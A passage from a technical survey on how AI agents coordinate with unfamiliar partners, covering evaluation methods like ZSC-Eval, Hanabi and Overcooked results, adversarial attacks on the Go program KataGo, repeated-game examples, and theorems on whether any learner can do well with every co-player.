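Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *ZSC-Eval*, criticise the usual choices of test partner. Agents from self-play tend to resemble the partners used in training, and programs that imitate people may not behave much like real people. Testing several methods against each other's agents can be unfair, because some methods may have trained with partners very similar to those in the test.

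Their alternative starts by training many partners with different preferences. Each partner receives the game's normal reward plus a bonus or penalty for certain events, such as picking up a dish. A second agent learns an approximate best response to each partner.

Next comes the choice of which partners to use. Two cooks can behave quite differently and still require the same response from the robot, in which case the second adds little to the test. Wang and colleagues therefore look for partners whose *best responses* differ. They describe each best response by how often various events occur, and measure the similarity of every pair. For two best responses with similarity s, on a scale where 1 means identical, the diversity of the set is the determinant

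1 × 1 − s × s = 1 − s²

This measure is 0 if the best responses are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. The same calculation extends to larger sets. Versions of the chosen partners from earlier in training are also added to include less skilled partners.

Finally, they score an agent by comparing it with the best response to the same partner:

proximity = (agent's return with the partner) / (best response's return with the partner)

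If a robot delivers 8 of a possible 10 soups with a slow cook and 12 of a possible 20 with an expert, its scores are 0.8 and 0.6. Its average return is higher with the expert, even though it achieved a smaller share of what was possible. Dividing by the best possible result addresses the problem that a skilled partner can hide a robot's poor coordination.

Wang and colleagues applied the test to a football exercise in which different programs control three attackers and a goalkeeper's team of defenders. Agents trained in self-play scored 0.20, about a fifth of what was possible with their new teammates. Six methods designed for unfamiliar partners scored between 0.66 and 0.81. However, the best responses are only approximate, and the average includes only the middle half of the results, so the partners with whom an agent fails completely may not count at all.

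They also checked their test against people. In two Overcooked kitchens, they ranked five training methods by how well the resulting agents did with human partners, then ranked them again with each of three kinds of artificial partner. They compared each of these rankings with the human one using rank correlation, where 1 means the order was the same and 0 means the two orders were unrelated.

| Artificial partners | Correlation with human ranking, Coordination Ring | Correlation with human ranking, Counter Circuit |
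|---|---|---|
| Chosen by ZSC-Eval | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Programs imitating people | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Agents from self-play | 0.70 | 0.10 |

With only five methods, a high correlation can easily arise by chance. Self-play ranked last with people and with all three kinds of artificial partner, so only the order of the other four methods differed, but it could differ a lot. In Counter Circuit, the methods that ranked first and fourth with people swapped places when the partners were self-play agents.

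Results also depend on the kitchen layout. In two commonly used layouts, self-play agents did well with unfamiliar partners and the methods' scores barely differed. The methods differed more clearly in layouts that required more frequent interaction or had several recipes. Relative to what was possible, the specialised methods also did worse with expert partners than with moderately skilled ones. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone still has to decide which events to reward, and that the resulting partners may not represent everyone an agent will meet.

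### Imitations of people, and people

Programs that imitate people make more realistic test partners in games with many human records. The *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) built Hanabi agents from more than 100,000 human games, then improved them with reinforcement learning while limiting how far they could drift from human play. Other teams can play with these agents only through an online service, which makes it harder to tailor an entry to them.

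Agents tend to lose more with partners trained by a different method than with partners from other runs of their own method. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) reports that agents trained with Other-Play in three-player Hanabi averaged 23.98 points with copies of themselves, 17.36 with agents from other runs, and 12.18 in teams that included a bot trained to imitate people.

Hu and colleagues had earlier tested two Hanabi agents with 20 members of a board game club, who knew the game but were not experts. The agent trained by self-play averaged 23.99 points with its training partner and 20.99 with agents that differed only in their random seed, a loss of 13 per cent. With people it averaged 9.15, a loss of 62 per cent. Some of this drop may be due to the people's skill, since two club members playing together might not reach 24 either.

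That doesn't explain the difference between the two agents, because both played the same decks. The Other-Play agent averaged 15.75 with people, and it scored higher than the self-play agent on 15 of the 20 decks and tied on two. Cross-play had also favoured Other-Play, but it didn't show how badly the self-play agent would do with people.

Points may not capture everything that matters to a human partner. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* also measures how often the players block each other per delivery and includes participants' ratings of how smoothly they worked together.

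*Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) reports that such studies are expensive and that researchers still rarely check whether rankings from artificial partners hold up with people. It describes a planned check with 100 participants, each of whom will play alone and with four types of agent. Comparing each person's results with their solo score should help separate the agent's contribution from the person's skill.

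## Does the difficulty depend on whether the players' interests agree?

How well an agent can prepare for unfamiliar co-players depends greatly on how far their interests agree with its own, because a co-player's goals limit what it is likely to do. A chess opponent wants the agent to lose, a second cook who shares the reward for each soup wants it to succeed, and many other co-players, such as drivers on a busy road, want something in between.

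### Opposed interests

A two-player game is *zero-sum* if whatever one player gains, the other loses. In rock-paper-scissors, the winner gets 1, the loser gets −1 and a draw is worth 0. Suppose an opponent plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities r, p and s. The expected payoffs are then:

- Rock: s − p
- Paper: r − s
- Scissors: p − r

These add up to zero whatever r, p and s are. So a player who picks each option a third of the time breaks even on average against anyone, including a program built to beat that player.

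Every finite two-player zero-sum game has a policy of this kind. Let π* and σ* be an equilibrium, and let v, the *value* of the game, be the first player's expected return when both follow it. The opponent wants that return to be as low as possible, and σ* is already a best response to π*, so no other policy can push it lower:

J(π*, σ) ≥ v for every opponent σ

Players in these games also don't need a shared convention for choosing an equilibrium. If they learned different ones, the first player's policy still guarantees a return of at least v, and the second player's policy keeps that return from going above v, so the return is exactly v.

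However, the guarantee covers only v. Against someone who always plays rock, the random player still breaks even on average, while a player who noticed the pattern could win every round with paper. *Mastering Zero-Shot Interactions in Cooperative and Competitive Simultaneous Games* (Mahlau, Schubert and Rosenhahn, 2024) describes an agent, Albatross, that tries to collect such gains. It represents each opponent's skill by a number, the temperature τ, and models the opponent as choosing each action with probability proportional to e^(τ × the action's value). If one action is worth 1 and another 0, an opponent with τ = 0 picks the better one half the time, and an opponent with τ = 1 picks it 73 per cent of the time. Albatross estimates τ from the opponent's moves during the game and adapts its play to that estimate. In Battlesnake, a game in which all players move at once, it exploited weak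 opponents better than an agent trained in the style of AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-play program for board games. But exploiting an opponent means giving up some safety, because a player who switches to paper can lose to someone who played rock as a lure and then switches to scissors.

The guarantee also holds only for an exact equilibrium strategy, which trained agents rarely have. An agent's *exploitability* is how far below v the best possible opponent can push its return. A player who chooses rock 40 per cent of the time and paper and scissors 30 per cent each has an exploitability of 0.1, because an opponent who always plays paper gains 0.4 − 0.3 per round on average. Go has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, so nobody can calculate a Go program's exploitability exactly, but an opponent that beats the program shows that it is exploitable.

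### Beating a superhuman Go program

Idealised versions of self-play provably converge to an equilibrium. In practice, self-play corrects only the mistakes that the agent's own copies learn to exploit. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, looked for uncorrected mistakes in KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learned by self-play and chooses moves using a neural network and a search through possible continuations.

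Wang and colleagues froze KataGo and trained an adversary against it. The adversary could query KataGo's network to predict its replies, but could not read its weights. It first trained against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it started to win.

The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo without search, after training with 0.13 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo. The researchers then barred KataGo from passing while the result was still open, and this adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

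When they repeated the training, a second adversary found a different weakness. It lures KataGo into building a ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo typically puts its chance of winning above 99 per cent for most of the game, and often recognises the danger only one move before the capture. More search helped KataGo, but not enough:

| Positions KataGo examines per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
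|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

When KataGo searches 4,096 positions per move, it is much stronger than the best human players. The adversary is a poor Go player that loses to amateurs, yet it beats KataGo. Since KataGo beats amateurs, the three form a cycle like rock, paper and scissors.

This adversary is unusual as an unseen opponent, because it trained at length against KataGo. It won only 6.1 and 3.5 per cent of games against two other superhuman programs that it had never met. However, a Go expert on the team learned its strategy by studying its games, and won more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online without help from a computer. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would be virtually certain to win.

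KataGo's developers then started 0.08 per cent of its training games from positions with the trick already under way. The original adversary's win rate fell to almost nothing. After more training against the improved networks, the adversary used a slightly different version of the trick to win 47 per cent of games against KataGo searching 4,096 positions per move.

In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), Tseng and colleagues tested three defences, and new attacks beat all of them. The first defence was further training on hand-built positions. *Beyond the Board*, FAR AI's account of the research, reports that a new attacker beat a December 2023 KataGo network trained this way in 65 per cent of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, and in 27 per cent when it searched 65,536. The researchers also found an unrelated "gift attack", in which KataGo inexplicably gives away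 two stones. Another defence alternated between training new attackers and training KataGo to resist them, but another variant of the ring trick still beat the resulting network in 90 per cent of games.

Finally, Tseng and colleagues replaced KataGo's type of network with a vision transformer, which processes the board differently. The new program reached professional level but lost 78 per cent of its games to an attacker adapted to it, even when searching 65,536 positions per move. The weakness therefore doesn't come only from KataGo's type of network. They suggest the cause is either AlphaZero-style training or deep learning more generally.

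*ResTNet* (2024) reports that a network combining both designs greatly reduces the success rate of the ring attack, from an average of 70 per cent. But a known attack is easier to resist than one retrained against the new defence, and the problem apparently persists. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), quotes the Go champion Ke Jie as saying in August that people can beat the best programs by playing dumb, making messy moves that the program passively follows. This is his own account, not a measured win rate.

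KataGo remains superhuman against opponents who don't know how to exploit it, so self-play in Go generalises very well to ordinary new opponents but badly to those who have studied the agent. Failures can also be milder, as in Running With Scissors, where Vezhnevets and colleagues' self-play agents scored close to zero against specialists, missing easy gains but not losing heavily.

### Shared interests and the lever game

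Shared interests don't necessarily make strangers easier to play with. A cooperative game can have several equally good equilibria, and players who follow different ones may do badly together. In a two-player zero-sum game, the players can take their strategies from different equilibria and still be in equilibrium.

Hu and colleagues illustrate the problem with a game in which two players each pull one of ten levers without communicating. Nine of the levers pay 1 point if both players pull the same one, and the tenth pays 0.9. The nine have no labels or positions that both players know, so the players can't rely on a rule such as "pull the leftmost one".

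A pair that trains together by self-play settles on one of the nine levers and scores 1. Players from different pairs choose the same lever one time in nine, so they score 0.11 on average. Two strangers who both pull the odd lever score 0.9 every time. Self-play never learns this solution because the odd lever is always slightly worse for a pair that trains together.

Hu and colleagues' method, *other-play*, finds the odd lever by using the game's symmetries. A symmetry, written φ, is a relabelling of states, actions and observations that leaves the rules and rewards unchanged. Swapping any two of the nine levers is a symmetry, but swapping one of them with the odd lever is not, since the payoffs would change. Self-play maximises J(π₁, π₂), where π₁ and π₂ are the two players' policies. Other-play maximises

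the average of J(π₁, φ(π₂)) over all symmetries φ

where φ(π₂) is the partner's policy after relabelling. If both players' policy is "pull lever 3", the relabelled partner may pull any of the nine, and the average is 0.11. If it is "pull the odd lever", relabelling changes nothing and the average is 0.9.

At the start of every training episode, the program gives each agent its own random relabelling of the environment. Hu and colleagues compare this to domain randomisation. The agents share an environment but see it labelled differently, so an arbitrary signal that depends on a label stops working. For symmetries, a technique for handling unfamiliar environments therefore carries over to unfamiliar partners.

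However, the odd lever pays only if the partner also pulls it:

| | Partner trained by self-play | Partner trained by other-play |
|---|---|---|
| Agent trained by self-play | 0.11 | 0 |
| Agent trained by other-play | 0 | 0.9 |

The agents' designers therefore also face a coordination game. Hu and colleagues prove that if neither designer can rely on labels, the best outcome is for both to use other-play. But a designer whose agent will meet self-play agents does better with self-play.

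### What a hint means in Hanabi

Conventions are harder to avoid in a long game with hidden information, because almost any action can become a signal. In Hanabi, a player who hears "this card is green" learns a fact about the card, which *Off-Belief Learning* calls grounded information. If the players also have a convention of giving colour hints only for cards that can be played immediately, the same hint means "play this card". More conventions can build on that one. For example, a player who responds to the hint with a different action may be signalling that this action is more urgent.

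Swapping two card colours throughout the game leaves Hanabi unchanged, so Hu and colleagues used these swaps as their symmetries. Other-play raised the average score of separately trained agents from 2.52 points out of 25 to 15.32. When the agents also learned to predict which cards were playable, other-play raised the average from 17.65 to 22.07. In the tests with board game club members, human-AI pairs lost all their lives in 45 per cent of games with the other-play agent and 85 per cent with the self-play agent.

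Other-play has several limits:

- It removes only conventions that break a symmetry. One agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". This is just as arbitrary as a meaning for green alone, but it survives any swapping of colours.
- Someone has to supply the symmetries. Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, note that finding them is computationally hard. They trained a ladder of agents instead, each learning to play with the one below, and got competitive results.
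- Many partners have their own habits and didn't train to avoid conventions. Yang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner*, tested a method that uses a broader class of symmetries with 12 unfamiliar partners who had various preferences. In an open layout, it scored 101 points, while an agent that tried to infer the partner's location and habits scored 249. In one of the four layouts, the two were almost equal.

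### Off-belief learning

*Off-belief learning* prevents conventions without needing a list of symmetries. At each turn, the agent chooses as if a fixed policy π₀ had taken all past actions, while everyone will follow the new policy π₁ from now on. The value of an action a is then

Σ P(h | what the agent has seen, if π₀ took the past actions) × (expected return after a, if everyone then follows π₁)

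where the sum runs over every possible hidden situation h, such as the cards in the agent's own hand.

Suppose a partner hints that an agent's card is green, and the colour and the other cards in view imply a 40 per cent chance that the card is playable. If π₀ acts at random, the partner was equally likely to give the hint whether or not the card was playable. The hint therefore reveals only the colour, the chance stays at 40 per cent, and the agent won't play the card based on a guess about what its partner meant. But the agent expects its partner to act sensibly in future, so it will use a turn to give useful facts. An agent that learned a best response to a random partner would not, because a random partner wouldn't act on them.

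The resulting policy can become the π₀ for a second level. If a level-1 agent gives this hint with probability 0.6 when the card is playable and 0.2 when it isn't, the chance that the card is playable rises to

(0.4 × 0.6) / (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.2) = 67 per cent

The agents therefore interpret their partner's intentions to some extent again, but separately trained agents should all arrive at the same interpretation. The paper proves that a given π₀ leads to a unique π₁ if the agents take turns and keep a little randomness in their choices.

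These are the average scores in two-player Hanabi:

| Method | With its training partner | With separately trained agents | With a bot imitating people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.83 |
| Other-play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

The self-play agents used varied network designs, so their row isn't strictly comparable with the others. At level 1, players can score almost 21 points with no conventions at all. Conventions therefore add only about three points when a pair shares them, but self-play agents lose more than 20 points when they don't share them.

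Higher levels of off-belief learning did not help with every partner. With a bot that favoured colour hints, the score rose from 13.21 points at level 1 to 21.78 at level 4. With a bot that favoured number hints, it peaked at 15.99 at level 2 and then fell to 14.46. Off-belief agents also can't agree on new conventions during a game, which people often do.

The uniqueness proof fails when players act simultaneously, because off-belief learning in a one-step game is the same as self-play. The players can instead move in turn, with the first move hidden from the second player, but this still doesn't solve the lever game. The second player assumes that the first pulled a lever at random, so each of the nine is worth 0.1 on average and the odd lever 0.09. It therefore picks one of the nine. The first player does the same, so they again match one time in nine.

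Ordinary self-play does even better in Hanabi when training includes a large entropy bonus, which rewards agents for acting randomly. Forkel and colleagues tested this with teams of two to five players, and in their mixed teams every player came from a different training run.

| Players | Small bonus: trained together / mixed team | Large bonus: trained together / mixed team |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.51 / 15.45 | 24.48 / 24.45 |
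| 3 | 24.76 / 3.57 | 24.48 / 24.28 |
| 4 | 24.59 / 0.31 | 24.34 / 24.10 |
| 5 | 24.09 / 0.32 | 23.32 / 21.27 |

With a small bonus, mixed teams of four or five scored almost nothing, presumably because more players' conventions have to match. A large bonus nearly eliminated this drop in score. But the agents in these teams all ran the same program, and the results don't show how such agents would do with people. The method also fails in games where cooperation requires players to act almost without randomness. In one such game, a player gives up a lot of reward to show the other whether a hidden pet is a cat or a dog.

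### When nothing stands out

Other-play succeeds in the lever game because one lever is different. If all ten levers gave a reward of 1, no policy chosen in advance could match a stranger's choice more than one time in ten on average. To do better, the players would need to settle on a lever during the game.

In *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2026) built a game like this. Two agents have seven steps to deliberate, then must choose the same card out of five. Self-play agents chose the same card every time with their training partners but matched strangers only at the chance rate of one in five. Other-play agents stayed at chance even with their training partners, and none of the tested entropy bonuses raised the match rate with strangers.

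MATE adds a signal to other-play. Each agent sees its partner's attention map from the previous step, which shows how much weight the partner's network gave to each part of the picture. During training, agents are also rewarded for attending to objects that their partner will soon attend to, much as two people follow each other's gaze to the same card.

Such a signal is powerful. Suppose each player starts by looking at a random card and, whenever their cards differ, tosses a coin to decide whether to switch to the other's card. Each round brings them together with probability 1/2, because they match if exactly one of them switches. They start out mismatched with probability 0.8, so after six rounds they are still mismatched with probability 0.8 × (1/2)⁶, or about 1 per cent.

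MATE agents matched 87 per cent of the time with their training partners and 82 per cent with separately trained ones. The comparison with other-play is a little unfair, because the other-play agents could not see their partner's attention. But seeing it was not enough on its own. When Benintendi and colleagues removed either the random relabelling or the training to attend to objects, success with separately trained partners fell to chance.

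The benefit was smaller in a version of Overcooked where only one cook knows the recipe. With separately trained partners, MATE averaged 132 points, high-entropy training 125 and other-play 117, with overlapping margins of error. During training, MATE also needs a program that picks out the relevant objects. The researchers have not tested MATE with people, who don't transmit attention maps, although a gaze-tracking camera might supply something similar.

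### Mixed interests

In most situations, co-players' interests partly agree and partly conflict, and neither kind of safeguard works well. The standard example is the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In a ten-round version, each player gets 3 per round if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0.

An agent might meet an unconditional cooperator, an unconditional defector, or a reciprocator who cooperates in the first round and then copies the agent's previous move. The agent's total scores would be:

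| Agent's policy | With the cooperator | With the reciprocator | With the defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Always defect | 50 | 14 | 10 |
| Reciprocate | 30 | 30 | 9 |
| Best response to that co-player | 50 | 32 | 10 |

The best response to the cooperator or the defector is to defect in every round. The best response to the reciprocator is to cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the last, when it can no longer retaliate. No single fixed behaviour is therefore best against all three.

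An agent can still guarantee itself at least 10 points against any co-player by always defecting, and no policy can guarantee more. In a zero-sum game, the guaranteed amount is also the most an agent can get from a competent opponent. In this game, it is a third of what two cooperators each earn, and an agent that always defects gets 14 points against the reciprocator when it could have had 32.

Other-play doesn't help either, because the two actions have different consequences and so can't be relabelled like the levers. The agent also can't assume that a stranger wants it to do well, since prosocial agents in Melting Pot were easily exploited.

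The obvious solution is to identify the co-player. But the cooperator and the reciprocator behave identically while the agent cooperates, so the agent can only tell them apart by defecting. Suppose the agent defects in the first round and cooperates in the second. A co-player that defects in the first round is the defector, one that defects only in the second is the reciprocator, and one that defects in neither is the cooperator. If the agent plays the best response from then on, it scores 48 with the cooperator, 31 with the reciprocator and 9 with the defector, which is close to the best possible with each.

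This plan fails against a fourth kind of co-player, which cooperates until the agent first defects and then always defects. The agent mistakes it for the reciprocator, offers cooperation again, and scores 12 points when it could have scored 32. Testing a co-player can change how it behaves afterwards, whereas a robot can test whether a floor is slippery without making it more so. Other players can also learn to exploit an agent that adapts quickly, although adaptive agents have learned to cooperate by inferring each other's behaviour.

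Players whose interests partly conflict may also need a convention. Suppose two delivery robots from different companies meet at a narrow doorway. If one goes first and the other waits, the first gets 2 points and the other gets 1. If both go or both wait, neither gets anything. There are two efficient equilibria, as with a pair of identical levers, but each robot prefers a different one. The only equilibrium in which both use the same strategy is for each to go with probability 2/3. Each then averages 0.67 points, less than the 1 point a robot would get by always giving way to one that always goes.

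Strangers are hardest to play with, in principle, when interests are mixed. In a two-player zero-sum game, an agent with an equilibrium policy doesn't need to know who its opponent is. In a cooperative game, it may need to know its partner's conventions, but the partner is trying to make itself understood. When interests are mixed, an agent has to infer a stranger's goals as well as predict its actions. The stranger may have reasons to mislead it, and playing safe can give up most of the available reward.

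Results from trained agents don't follow the same order. The largest losses in these experiments come from cooperative games, such as the fall from 24.09 points to 0.32 in five-player Hanabi. This is partly because a Hanabi team that misunderstands its hints can score almost nothing, whereas two defectors in a prisoner's dilemma still earn something. The losses in Hanabi have also been much easier to repair than KataGo's weakness. Changing one training setting removed most of the Hanabi losses, while new attacks have beaten each defence that Tseng and colleagues tried for KataGo.

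## Can any learner be guaranteed to do well with every co-player?

The failures in Hanabi and Go came from particular ways of training agents, so a better learning algorithm might avoid them. Whether any algorithm could do well with every possible co-player, given unlimited time to learn about each one, is a mathematical question. The answer depends on how we define doing well and which co-players we allow.

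### Regret when the partner reacts

Loftin and Oliehoek consider an agent that repeats one simple game with the same partner forever. The agent knows the payoffs but not the partner's strategy, which can depend on everything the two have done so far. One of their examples fits easily into a kitchen. In every round, a robot carries a dish round the counter, either clockwise or anticlockwise. The cook can walk either way too, or stay at her own station. The robot's points are:

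| | Cook walks clockwise | Cook walks anticlockwise | Cook stays put |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot walks clockwise | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Robot walks anticlockwise | 0 | 2 | 1 |

The robot may be working with Clara or with Anna. Clara walks clockwise until the robot first goes anticlockwise, and then she stays put for good. Anna does the same with the directions swapped. Game theorists call this kind of strategy a *grim trigger*.

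If the robot's first move is right, it can earn 2 points in every round, but if it is wrong, the robot earns nothing in that round and 1 point in every later round. If the robot starts clockwise with probability p and never changes direction, its long-run average is 2p + (1 − p) = 1 + p with Clara and p + 2(1 − p) = 2 − p with Anna. These averages add up to 3 for any p, and changing direction later can only lower them, so no policy can guarantee more than 1.5 with both cooks. The robot can guarantee 1.5 by tossing a coin to choose its direction before the first round and then keeping to it.

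How badly the robot has done depends on what we compare it with. Suppose it starts clockwise with Anna and they play 100 rounds. It earns 0 in the first round and 1 in each later round, for a total of 99.

*External regret*, the usual measure in the theory of repeated games, is the difference between what the best single action would have earned against the partner's actual moves and what the learner earned. Anna walked anticlockwise once and then stayed put 99 times, so the robot would have earned 2 + 99 = 101 by always going anticlockwise. The robot's regret is 2 points, or 0.02 per round, and this average shrinks towards zero as the game goes on.

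But if the robot had gone anticlockwise from the start, Anna would never have stopped walking, and it would have earned 200. *Adaptive regret* takes her reaction into account. Let V(π, σ) be the long-run average reward per round when the robot follows π and its partner follows σ. Then

adaptive regret = (the highest V(e, σ) of any alternative e) − V(π, σ)

where the alternatives come from a fixed list, such as "always clockwise" and "always anticlockwise". Here the adaptive regret is 2 − 1 = 1 point per round, although the external regret is practically zero. A robot that tosses a coin has an expected adaptive regret of 0.5 with either cook.

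### Partners who forgive

Few cooks would punish a robot forever for one wrong turn, but Loftin and Oliehoek point out that a partner might well fall back on a safe routine if the robot doesn't behave as expected at first. The obvious next step is to exclude unforgiving partners and see whether a guarantee becomes possible.

A guarantee is possible when the co-player is *flexible*. Let μ be the average reward the learner would eventually earn by repeating an action. A co-player is flexible if, whatever has happened before, the expected gap between μ and the learner's average reward over a trial of s rounds is at most c/sʳ, where c and r are positive constants. This means that a trial of some fixed length always gives a good estimate of an action's value. Algorithms that try each action for longer and longer periods can then reduce their adaptive regret to zero.

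However, many partners who learn are not flexible. A standard model of a learner is *fictitious play*, in which a player counts how often the other has chosen each action and plays a best response to those frequencies. Suppose the cook does this and shares the robot's points. After 100 clockwise rounds, the robot tries going anticlockwise. The cook keeps walking clockwise until the robot has gone anticlockwise more often than clockwise, which takes 101 rounds. A trial of 50 rounds earns nothing, even though anticlockwise would be worth 2 points a round in the long run. After 1,000 clockwise rounds, a trial of 1,000 would be just as misleading. No fixed trial length is enough, because the cook takes longer to switch the more rounds she has already played.

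Loftin and Oliehoek therefore define a broader class. A partner is *open-ended* if each alternative on the robot's list has a long-run average that doesn't depend on what happened earlier, no matter how long that average takes to emerge. Unlike Clara and Anna, the cook who uses fictitious play is open-ended, because the robot can always get her to change her behaviour eventually.

For open-ended partners, there is no guarantee. For every N of 3 or more, the theorem describes a game with N actions per player in which any learning algorithm meets some open-ended partner with whom its adaptive regret is at least

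½ × ((N − 2)/N − δ)²

where δ can be as small as one likes. The game is a plain coordination game that pays 1 point if the players choose the same action and 0 if they don't. With 3 actions, the bound approaches 0.056 points per round. With 10 it approaches 0.32, and with very many actions it approaches 0.5.

### How to defeat any learner

The proof builds a partner that exploits the particular learner. The first case, in the game with 10 actions, is a learner that always settles on one action eventually. The partner chooses at random for long enough that the learner has almost certainly settled. From then on, whenever the learner has just chosen a certain secret action, the partner chooses that action next. Otherwise it keeps choosing at random. The secret action is the one the learner was least likely to settle on, so the learner settles on it with a probability of at most 1 in 10. If the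 learner settles on any other action, it matches the partner a tenth of the time. The learner therefore averages at most about 0.2 points per round when it could have averaged 1, a regret of at least about 0.8.

A learner that never stops exploring avoids this, but a different partner defeats it. Each time the learner switches to a new action, this partner estimates how long the learner is likely to keep playing it, chooses at random for that long, and then starts to match. Any of the ten actions would earn 1 point per round if the learner kept playing it for long enough, but the learner almost always switches too soon, so it averages about 0.1. Making the learner more patient doesn't help, because the partner then waits longer before matching.

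Some learners might either settle or never settle. Let g be the probability that the learner never settles when its partner chooses at random. The learner then loses at least 0.8 − g points per round with the partner who has the secret action, and at least 0.8 × g with the partner who outwaits it. Its worst-case loss is smallest when these two amounts are equal, at g = 0.44, where it loses about 0.36 points per round. The theorem's formula gives a simpler and slightly lower bound.

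Both partners depend on complete knowledge of the learner's algorithm. If the learner might either stop switching or continue, it may be impossible to program the partner, because the partner would have to work out whether the learner will ever switch again, and that calculation might never end. Loftin and Oliehoek left open whether a computable learner could succeed with every computable open-ended partner. However, the partner can be an ordinary program if the learner never stops exploring, as is the case for the algorithms that have guarantees with flexible partners.

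A partner of this kind is also very strange, because if it shares the reward, it gives up most of its own points to frustrate the learner. Loftin and Oliehoek suggest ruling such partners out by assuming that people adapt only when they have a reason to. For instance, a cook who is sure that the robot will always walk clockwise gains nothing from a grim trigger, since walking clockwise is easier and earns as much. They leave the design of algorithms for partners who fit this assumption to future work.

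### Predicting someone who is predicting you

In economics, Kalai and Lehrer (1993) had already shown, in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, that two players who learn by Bayes' rule and always play a best response learn to predict each other and eventually play approximately an equilibrium of the repeated game. The result assumes that their beliefs contain the "grain of truth" described earlier. The equilibrium may be a poor one. For example, two cooks who both take the slow route are in equilibrium if neither would gain by switching alone.

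The condition is also hard to meet. *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 1996) shows this with the game of matching pennies, in which two players each show one side of a coin. The matcher wins if the sides are the same, and the mismatcher wins if they differ. Suppose each player thinks the other always shows heads, always shows tails or tosses the coin every time, and gives each of these three strategies some probability.

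The first round eliminates one of the two constant strategies. From then on, the matcher can do no better than repeat what the mismatcher showed in that round. By the same reasoning, the mismatcher should keep showing the opposite of the matcher's first choice. If both begin with heads, the matcher keeps showing heads and the mismatcher switches permanently to tails, so the matcher loses every round after the first. The matcher has now seen the mismatcher show both heads and tails, so it concludes that the mismatcher must be tossing the coin and has no reason to change. Neither player's actual plan was among the three the other considered possible.

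Adding these plans to the list would only make the best response more complicated again. *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 2003) gives a general argument for why this keeps happening:

1. Any strategy without randomness that the matcher might use has an "evil twin", a strategy for the mismatcher that beats it in every round.
2. If the matcher could learn to predict the twin, the matcher would notice the losses and do something else. The original strategy was therefore not a best response to beliefs that allow for the twin.
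3. The twin is hardly more complicated than the original. It can run the same program and show the opposite side of the coin. Anyone who thinks the original is a plausible strategy for one player should think the twin is plausible for the other.

Three reasonable requirements conflict. Each player should be able to learn to predict every strategy on a list of strategies the other might use. Each should have a best response that is on the other's list. The lists should treat the players alike and include trivial variations of the strategies on them. These requirements conflict in matching pennies, rock-paper-scissors and many coordination games, however much the players care about the future, and the conflict remains if they optimise only approximately. It doesn't arise in the repeated prisoner's dilemma with impatient players, because defecting every time is a best response whatever they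 believe. Nachbar claims only that cautious beliefs are not enough to prevent prediction from failing, not that failure is certain or even likely.

In some games, prediction is certain to fail. *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (Foster and Young, 2001) describes a game of matching pennies played for snacks, in which neither player knows how much the other likes each snack. If the matcher is confident that the mismatcher will show tails, they will certainly show tails too. A mismatcher who predicts well will foresee this and show heads, making the matcher's prediction wrong. Both players can predict well only if at least one of them chooses at random.

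But a perfectly rational player chooses at random only if both options are worth exactly the same. Suppose the mismatcher expects heads with probability 0.127. Showing heads means buying the matcher an ice cream cone if the coins match and winning a bag of chips if they don't. Showing tails means winning a coke or buying a milkshake. The mismatcher is indifferent only if

0.127 × (buying a cone) + 0.873 × (winning chips) = 0.127 × (winning a coke) + 0.873 × (buying a milkshake)

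where each bracket stands for how much the mismatcher values that result. If tastes vary continuously, the probability that someone's tastes satisfy this equation exactly is zero. Only a finite number of histories can lead up to any given round, so there are too few possible predictions to change that. In every round, at least one player is therefore predicting badly.

That version of the argument applies to players who care only about the current round. Foster and Young extend it to players who plan ahead, whatever their beliefs and however they learn from each other's actions. They use slightly altered zero-sum games in which every equilibrium involves randomising over all the actions. With probability one, some player never learns to predict. Foster and Young write in the published abstract that predictions differ substantially from the truth "a positive fraction of the time".

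In these games, however, bad predictions need not lead to low payoffs. A player who tosses a coin in every round gets close to the value of the game without predicting anything. Average behaviour can also look orderly. If both players use fictitious play in ordinary matching pennies, each shows heads about half the time in the long run, though neither chooses at random.

The prospects are better in coordination games. Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, observes that an evil twin in such a game also harms itself. If the robot always walks clockwise, its twin always walks anticlockwise, and both earn nothing. A partner who wanted to do well and could see what was happening would never keep doing this, so the robot only needs to be able to predict partners who are themselves playing well. With this weaker requirement, Nachbar's conflict disappears in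 many coordination games, though it remains in matching pennies and rock-paper-scissors if the players are impatient enough.

Norman also proves a positive result for coordination games in which the players' strategies can depend only on a limited number of recent rounds. If both players know the limit and start by treating all such strategies as equally likely, some near-optimal strategies lead them to eventually match by chance, keep matching, and learn to predict each other.

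Loftin and Oliehoek's theorem is also about coordination games, but in their setting a partner who wastes reward can defeat the learner. Norman assumes that both players are trying to do well and start with suitable beliefs. Neither result covers a stranger who means well but starts with quite different beliefs.

### Guarantees for some partners

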